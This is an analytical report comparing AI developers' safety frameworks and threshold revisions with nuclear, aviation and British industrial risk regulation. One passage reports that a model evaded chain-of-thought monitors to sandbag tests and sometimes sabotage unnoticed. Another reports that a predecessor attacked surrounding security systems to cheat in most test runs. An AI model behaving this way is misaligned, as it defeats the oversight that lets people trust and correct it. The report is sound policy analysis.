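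OpenAI stated the requirements for Astra's safeguards in the announcement itself. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI also wrote there that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. The public therefore learned on a single day of the ruling on Astra's capability, the standard for its safeguards and the ruling that the safeguards met that standard. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a date for the broad release. The release came two days later, so anyone who wanted to dispute the standard beforehand had only those two days.

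Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 1 September, when the company made the designation, OpenAI could say that it had the necessary safeguards by then. If it began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule the level out, OpenAI should have stopped all development, but it continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The framework also requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it doesn't clearly state that such models trigger the halt. OpenAI did hold back a good deal of training and described the cost and delay to its research as great, and the executives who bore that cost also interpreted the rule.

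#### The grounds for release

OpenAI gave several reasons for thinking the safeguards were sufficient. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems would screen for misuse and stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorization. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and other defenders would get access later.

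The company also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, that gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

These improvements are large, but none of them directly measures the level of risk. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means that about one request in 12 got past the model. Suppose other filters stop nine in ten of those, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tried once would have a less than one in 100 chance of getting help, but someone who tried 20 times would have about a 16 per cent chance. OpenAI's filters may be much better, and someone who got some help would still be far from carrying out a successful attack. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what chance it would have considered too high.

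OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI said that it had seen this mostly when it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

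In effect, OpenAI accepted a model that behaved better in tests but was harder to monitor. Its framework has no rule for making that trade-off. The value of the good behaviour also depends on whether Astra acts the same way outside the tests. On 9 September, six days after Astra's general release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

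#### Decisions before release

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to give staff below the chief executive a clear instruction to stop in some emergencies. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This rule specifies what to do in case of doubt, which the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not.

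OpenAI has since proposed more decisions of this kind during training. On 28 September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and external release, with a review before the model moves from one stage to the next. A dangerous model would have to pass more reviews before it reached the public, but OpenAI would still conduct them.

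### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic openly weighs risks against benefits. Such a report covers every model the company has publicly deployed and some that only its staff use. It must include a risk-benefit determination, which is the company's ruling on whether the benefits justify the risks.

The policy covers risks in much more detail than benefits. Anthropic has to describe its threat models, tests and safeguards, and must say so when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. But the policy gives no method for measuring benefits or comparing them with harms, and it requires a separate analysis of benefits only when the company relies on marginal risk. It doesn't specify whether a benefit to customers can make up for a risk to people who never use the models, or whether Anthropic's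 own income from the models counts as a benefit.

The August report's wording on severe hidden misalignment ("very unlikely", with harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated") shows how much this leaves to the executives. One reader might take this to mean a one in 100 chance of misalignment and a 60 per cent chance of mitigation, which would put the risk of catastrophic harm at about four in 1,000. Another might assume one in 1,000 and 70 per cent, and arrive at three in 10,000. A benefit that justified the smaller risk might not justify one 13 times as large. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to be satisfied that the benefits outweighed the risk as they understood it before they could rule that the risks were justified. Readers can't check that judgement without knowing roughly what figure they had in mind.

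Anthropic kept its models in service after the report and continued releasing advanced models until it paused general releases on 30 November. It clarified in an April amendment that its policy allows it to pause whenever it sees fit. Few other companies have committed to publishing a risk-benefit determination, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require its leaders to state which benefits they weighed against the residual risk they accept.

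### What outsiders can do

Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers, who receive an almost complete version of a Risk Report and publish their opinion of it. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publicly disagree with the report's conclusions or redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review, which may be public or private.

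Without such a request, a review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. A model counts as highly capable when Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's ruling therefore helps determine whether outsiders must examine its reasoning. If Anthropic wrongly rules that a model fell short, that ruling could prevent the review most likely to expose the mistake.

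The review also normally starts after the executives have approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and it describes the practice as an experiment. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

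Embedded evaluators can see a decision while the company is still making it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

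A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the organizations that would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. The arrangement includes a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

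The comparison with bank examiners holds for access but not for authority. Examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR's staff can only report what they find. If they found that a new model's safeguards failed half the time, they could tell Anthropic's executives and publish a warning. The board, the Trust, employees, customers and legislators could act on that warning, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still release the model.

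The power to publish may still influence the decision. Executives who know that a critical report will appear have a reason to fix the problem first, and a board that might have accepted management's account can compare it with the report. The strength of this influence depends on timing. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning but only two days after the formal designation. An assessor's report published a month after the release could have led OpenAI to restrict the model, but the public would already have been using it.

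Assessors would also find it easier to hold a company to a definite standard. If OpenAI had set a limit of one successful jailbreak per 1,000 attempts against Astra's combined safeguards, an assessor who measured one in 200 could report that the company had broken its rule. Under the wording "sufficiently minimize", OpenAI can respond to the same measurement by saying that it considers one in 200 sufficient.

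## How companies revise their thresholds

A company can change the standards it sets for itself, even precise ones. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and the chief executive decides, unless the board reverses the decision. Neither company needs an outsider's approval or has to invite comments before making a change.

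Both companies publish logs of their changes, usually with reasons. A change tightens a capability threshold if a weaker model now triggers the safeguards, and loosens it if only a stronger one does. The companies describe many changes as clarifications. Some are, but clearing up an ambiguity also means choosing between a stricter and a looser reading.

### Anthropic's early changes

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running there. Reaching the threshold automatically triggered higher safety standards. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, turned it into a "checkpoint", at which staff test the model further and speed up their work on safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what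 the threats were, and that it no longer believed these abilities required ASL-3 protections at the level it first had in mind. The change made the policy less strict, though Anthropic did not mention any model close to the threshold.

Anthropic relaxed two testing rules at the same time, after failing to meet them. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to give the required sixfold buffer in scale between current models and the dangerous level, and it replaced that figure with informal estimates. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate a buffer so exactly. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, but it was judging the strictness of rules it had failed to meet.

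In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, saying that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. Less than eight weeks later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Under the old promise, it would probably have had to define the tests for ASL-4 by then.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for models that can do AI research. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. The table shows the history of the lower one, AI R&D-4, and what replaced it.

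| Date | What a model must be able to do | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | separated from a higher threshold |
| February 2026 | compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | loosened |
| April 2026 | the same, where progress means AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity | clarified, in the laxer direction |
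| July 2026 | the same, but the overall pace must rise, not merely exceed what it would be without AI | clarified, in the laxer direction |

Anthropic made the February change two weeks after saying that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the replacement was in substance the old upper threshold. A model that had been close to the threshold was now far below it. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case, a document explaining how it had dealt with the risks, once a model crossed AI R&D-4. However, it added a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work, and its Risk Reports may cover some of what the affirmative case would have contained.

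Anthropic made the April change because readers had found the February wording ambiguous. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers got twice as much done. Anthropic illustrates the first meaning with a baseline year in which developers use three times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If researchers instead become twice as productive and algorithms improve twice as fast, but the supply of chips grows as before, the gain is 3 × 9, or 27-fold, and the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic said on its updates page that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" on this point.

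The July change covers cases where progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9 times to 3, and AI systems doing research bring it back up to 9. They have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed because the overall pace is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This makes sense if the main worry is acceleration, but less so if the worry is how much research people have already handed over to AI systems, which was closer to the concern behind the entry-level threshold.

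Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the two later revisions look more like attempts to solve that problem than to escape a rule. The revisions still affect other parts of the policy, because Anthropic's mandatory outside review and its firmest promises about competitors both depend on the "highly capable" label, which in turn depends on this threshold.

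### The novel weapons threshold

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and gave no further reason in its changelog. The equivalent threshold from March 2025, before version 3.0, covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The current one concerns a well-funded team and a model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist.

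The new threshold is stricter than the 2025 one because it covers groups much smaller than a state programme, but looser because a model must replace an expert almost completely, whereas substantial help used to be enough. A model that helped governments a great deal but still needed a specialist to work with it might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic did not say whether this was true of any of its models.

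### From commitments to recommendations

In February 2026, Anthropic changed the purpose of all its thresholds with version 3.0 of its policy. It had previously called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model crossed a threshold and Anthropic could not provide the corresponding protections, it would have to stop training or deploying that model. In the new version, the most demanding standards are only recommendations for the industry.

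Anthropic loosened its security promises for future models without weakening any protection already in place. It had planned to protect its most capable future models to RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. That level now appears only among the recommendations, and Anthropic itself commits to keeping its existing ASL-3 security. The company also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with a reference to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund could find no explanation for those removals.

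### OpenAI's beta and version 2

OpenAI called its first thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories. Version 2 (April 2025) kept only the high and critical levels and rewrote most of the thresholds.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | helps an expert develop a novel threat, or a beginner make a known one | helps a beginner make a known threat | mostly loosened |
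| Biology, Critical | helps an expert make a highly dangerous novel threat, lets anyone make a known one, or does all the work itself | the first or the last of these | loosened |
| Cyberattack, Critical | finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devises and carries out novel attacks | does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out novel attacks | tightened |
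| AI research, Critical | does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a twofold gain in efficiency | is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time for several months | loosened |
| Nuclear and radiological | rated together with biology | no threshold | removed |
| Persuasion | four levels | no threshold | removed |

OpenAI wrote at the time that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks but soon would be. According to the company, they were approaching the High threshold for biology by June 2025. So OpenAI loosened its biological thresholds when a model was approaching one of them, although a model that gave a beginner the relevant help would have crossed either the old or the new version. OpenAI tightened its cyberattack threshold and applied the new wording to Astra 17 months later.

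OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they had played no operational role. This is hard to reconcile with the beta framework, which allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place. The beta also described what medium meant. In cybersecurity, for example, a medium model might let attackers work more than twice as fast on important tasks. Readers in 2023 could therefore see roughly how much dangerous ability OpenAI would tolerate in a released model, but they can't learn this from "sufficiently minimize", the phrase that replaced the medium limit.

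OpenAI had a good technical reason to change the test. It used to measure its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method it came to regard as flawed. A model that refuses a tester's question may still answer a more determined person. But OpenAI could have kept the ceiling and found a better way to test the safeguards.

OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion because, it said, the risks did not meet its new definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". A year later, it brought back harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote to explain how it meets its legal obligations.

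OpenAI also loosened its commitment to outside review. In the beta, it promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under version 2, third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios added that most of the document dated from 2023. That is true of its basic design, in which there is an internal advisory group and the chief executive makes the decisions, but less true of the thresholds. In its own announcement, OpenAI said more mildly that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond the current one.

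By early December OpenAI had not published a replacement. On 28 September it had said only that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices for safety documentation during training.

Meanwhile, OpenAI changed its rules outside the framework. Since August it has required continuous monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools and the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. This rule works as a new capability threshold, although OpenAI doesn't call it one. It tightened OpenAI's practice, and staff can apply it easily because they compare each model with one they already have. But OpenAI announced it in a blog post and could withdraw it without amending the framework.

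It is also unclear who is drafting the new version. In the beta, OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for proposing amendments, with the evidence for and against each. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind tightened its framework in April 2026 by adding its lower tier of thresholds, which brings models under scrutiny earlier. Meta tightened its own in the same month by no longer using "uniquely enable" as its main test. xAI removed its figure for deaths, but outsiders can't say with any confidence whether this made its threshold looser or tighter, because they don't know how many deaths the present wording requires.

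### When a competitor goes first

Some frameworks also let companies change their required safeguards in response to competitors without revising the framework. OpenAI added such a clause in version 2 of its framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

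Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium" risk. This slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the score after safeguards and the new clause still requires some safeguards. But the conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken them. If its safeguards stopped 99 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 50 per cent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to argue that overall risk had barely changed, but that is easy to argue if attackers can already use the rival's model.

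OpenAI may not need the clause to weaken its safeguards, because its Safety Advisory Group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. If the group approves weaker safeguards for that reason, the framework does not clearly require OpenAI to announce it.

Anthropic's policy has had an escape clause from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how it expanded. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it had to press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen in certain circumstances, rather than strict ones that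 it could relax because of competitors.

Anthropic describes three such circumstances. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument for safety that it recommends to others. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but won't necessarily delay anything.

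The most likely case seems to be that several developers have highly capable models and one of them is careless. Neither promise to delay applies in that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances the promises don't cover, but it doesn't commit to it.

#### The marginal risk argument

Anthropic could defend a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other developers already impose. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and relies partly on the marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Board and Trust approval is required if the argument plays a "major role" in the decision. Because the Responsible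 Scaling Officer interprets the policy, an executive who wants the release may also help decide whether it does.

The marginal-risk argument has a flaw that better documentation can't fix. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, an attacker needs only one of them, and together they add 0.1 attacks a year. If any one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use the other four and the number would stay at 0.1. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five together are responsible for all the extra attacks. Only a rule that applied to all five would reduce the number, which is Anthropic's own argument for regulation.

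### The argument over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. Williams and Freund report that, besides the collective-action problem, he cites a perverse incentive. If a company must adopt ruinously expensive safeguards or stop when a model crosses a threshold, its staff have a reason not to find that the model has crossed it. The public then gets a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky also stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and says that the highest security level in RAND's scheme is not currently possible. A company that promised to pause until it reached that level would in effect be promising to stop indefinitely.

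Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report would not. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They noted that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood the old commitment as binding. The escape clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic had not corrected the misunderstanding.

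They came round, on balance, by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the escape clause when the time came. They preferred a company that admitted what it would not do. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover models that only staff use, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on. (By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is a good deal easier than finishing them.)

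Williams and Freund make a persuasive case for candour about a promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep, but they don't show that the replacement had to be so modest. They suggest that Anthropic could have guaranteed a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability, without becoming much less competitive. They also objected that the old escape clause would tempt a company to understate its marginal risk. A company that defends a release on marginal risk under the new policy has the same temptation.

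Some of the criticism is now out of date. Critics wrote that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed its own argument, and Amodei's proposals and the company's draft bill have since gone a long way towards that. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. That doubt looked sound in August 2026. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under a framework that still contained a duty to halt, and Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time it had paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But on 30 November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models, although no published threshold required it to.

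So a company can feasibly pause alone, at least for a while, which weakens the collective-action argument against promising short pauses. A voluntary pause is also easier to end than a required one. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place before resuming, and an outsider could have asked whether it had. Under the current policy, its executives can resume when they judge that the benefits justify the risks.

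## How regulators set thresholds in other hazardous industries

An American nuclear reactor needs an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that has published a figure for how much a reactor should add to the risk of death for people living nearby. Aviation and chemical regulators have published figures too. In most cases, officials or their expert advisers started from risks that people already ran, decided how much more would be tolerable, turned the answer into something an engineer could check, and left much of the checking to industry.

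### Nuclear power: a thousandth of the ordinary risk

For about three decades, the American nuclear industry had no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left the regulator to define that. Engineers imagined serious accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and designed several layers of protection against them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, nobody directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" or calculated the risk they were accepting. Nobody had a method for calculating it until October 1975, when a federal study used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chances of various chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core. The method multiplies the probabilities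 of the steps in each chain.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to explain its safety philosophy better. In October 1980, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent it a trial set of limits, with an upper limit and a stricter goal for each risk. The committee used coal power as its benchmark for cancer deaths. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee proposed a limit of 10 cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

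The Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade body, proposed limiting the risk of death for a plant's most exposed neighbour to one in 100,000 a year, about four times what the NRC eventually allowed for early deaths and cancer deaths combined.

The NRC held two workshops in 1981 for people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a draft for comment in February 1982 and adopted a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983. During the trial, staff checked whether the goals would have changed earlier decisions, but they could not use the goals to license a plant. The commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, issued the final policy in August 1986, almost six years after the work began.

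The policy's overall goal is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. Two numerical objectives make this goal more precise. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

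Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1 per cent of that is 5 in 10 million. The same calculation for cancer, with a background risk of about 2 in 1,000, gives 2 in a million.

The commissioners chose a thousandth because they thought a risk that low would be of no special concern to people living or working near a plant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1 per cent. The commissioners did not claim to have derived the figure scientifically, or that a risk above it would necessarily be significant.

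Tying the limit to other accidents oddly lets reactors be more dangerous when accidental deaths rise. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 223,000 accidental deaths in 2023, many of them drug overdoses, which is nearly 7 for every 10,000 people. Repeating the NRC's calculation with that figure would raise the limit by about a third from its 1986 level.

### From a death rate to a reactor

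A plant's operator can't measure a neighbour's chance of dying in a meltdown, so the NRC's staff work with quantities closer to the machinery.

| Event | Limit per reactor per year | Connection with the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| Large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 | the containment building fails in no more than one core accident in ten |
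| Early death of an average person within a mile | 5 in 10 million | the release kills that person no more than one time in 20 |

The numbers are consistent with each other, but the NRC did not derive them all from the underlying health objective. The advisory committee had used one in 10,000 for core melts in 1980. The Atomic Industrial Forum defended the same figure by arguing that, with the number of reactors it expected, an accident like Three Mile Island would then happen only once in several decades. NRC staff later used existing risk studies to find a limit on early releases that would satisfy the health objective without being much too strict.

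In a 1986 policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, but it did not define "large". Staff spent several years trying to define it and concluded that any workable definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the policy's health objectives. The NRC gave up in 1993.

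In 1990 the commissioners decided not to make any of these figures a licensing requirement, because risk estimates were too uncertain. They would instead use the goals to judge whether the NRC's regulations were strict enough in general. The goals also help staff decide whether to order improvements at existing plants. If a change would cut the yearly chance of core damage by at least one in 10,000, staff treat the benefit as substantial and then ask whether it justifies the cost. If an owner wants to alter a plant whose estimated yearly chance of core damage is already above one in 10,000, the NRC expects the alteration not to increase that chance.

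In most industries, companies compare a risk estimate directly with a limit. Koessler and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an exception because it uses such limits indirectly. Its approach is close to what they recommend for AI.

#### What the goals leave out

The NRC's goals cover only deaths. In 1980 the advisory committee considered the loss of farmland and water supplies but proposed no numbers for it. The Fukushima accident of 2011 drove more than 100,000 people from their homes and killed few, if any, through radiation, so the goals would not cover most of its harm. Afterwards most of the committee's members wanted the NRC to explore a policy on economic damage, but in 2013 the commissioners chose instead to update their guidance on costs and benefits.

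The NRC also left sabotage out of the best-known nuclear risk threshold, because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Most of the AI companies' thresholds concern deliberate misuse, so the NRC's threshold offers no precedent for them.

#### Are the goals still in force?

The 1986 policy has never changed, but developers of new reactors can now get a licence without using its numbers. The NRC's alternative licensing rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants may use the 1986 health objectives, which the agency accepts, or propose their own measures of overall risk and their own limits, and the agency decides whether to accept them.

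The agency received 152 submissions on its 2024 draft of these rules. One commenter asked for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. Another wanted the health objectives in the rule, arguing that human health should come before efficiency, and a third wanted to exempt designs that would expose neighbours to very little radiation even in an accident. The NRC (2026) rejected all three requests in its published replies and gave its reasons. Then, in August, it issued a *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), which describes measures and limits its staff would accept, and took comments until 21 September.

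The NRC is revising much else under the president's Executive Order 14300. In September it proposed a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). It is also reconsidering the assumption that every additional dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer. In July it proposed dropping a 50-year-old principle of minimizing people's exposure, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). So a public regulator can also loosen its standards under pressure, but it has to publish a draft first, and opponents can challenge the final rule in court. Anthropic and OpenAI can change their frameworks without publishing a draft or facing such a challenge.

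### Aviation: one in a billion

The American rule on aircraft systems requires that any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". The rule gives no number, but the guidance specifies no more than one such failure in a billion flight hours.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at the figure. About 10 per cent of accidents involved aircraft systems rather than the crew, the weather or other factors, which came to four accidents in 10 million flight hours. Regulators aimed to reduce this to fewer than one in 10 million. They then assumed that about 100 failures in a large aircraft could cause a fatal accident, and divided the one in 10 million equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

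European regulators derive the target slightly differently in the guidance to their own version of the rule. They start from about one serious accident per million hours from all causes, a quarter of the rate implied by the federation's account. Ten per cent of that is one per 10 million hours, so they reach the same target without requiring an improvement. They also admit that they chose the figure of 100 failures "arbitrarily". The target depends as much on round numbers as on the accident record, although the record kept it in a realistic range.

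British and French authorities developed much of this approach in the 1960s, for automatic landing and for Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took it up in guidance to manufacturers. The FAA sorted failures in its first circular into probable, improbable and extremely improbable, and matched the classes to increasingly severe effects on safety. Regulators now use a longer scale, in which each step up in severity has to be 100 times rarer:

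| Effect of the failure | Highest tolerated frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: a significant reduction in safety margins or a heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a large reduction in safety margins, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 1 in a billion |

In August 2024, the FAA replaced the earlier circular with *AC 25.1309-1B*, which still explains how to calculate a failure's average probability per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data.

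No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead show compliance by calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent one can take over, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation assumes that the computers fail independently, but a single software error could stop both at once. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

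### Britain: reasonable practicability

Britain's figures originated in a planning dispute. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in his 1987 report that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments, and revised the text in 1992. In 2001 it extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

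HSE divides risks into three bands. It regards a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers, a level that only exceptional groups of workers had faced. It sets the limit ten times lower, at one in 10,000, for members of the public, because they don't choose the risk. It considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable, since people already face an average risk of death from all causes of about one in 100 a year over a lifetime. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator applies the same thresholds of one in 10,000 and one in a million to the public around a plant.

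Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. This duty comes from a 1974 Act. "Reasonably practicable" is defined by a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and means that a company must take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose a chemical plant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. Over 40 years, that is an average of 0.2 deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so on a simple comparison the company should spend up to £200,000 to eliminate the risk. If an inspector considered costs grossly disproportionate only when they exceeded ten times the benefit, the company would have to spend up to £2 million. A rough estimate of the risk can be enough for this calculation to be useful. If the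 risk were half the estimate, the limit would be £1 million, and a £100,000 precaution would still clearly be necessary.

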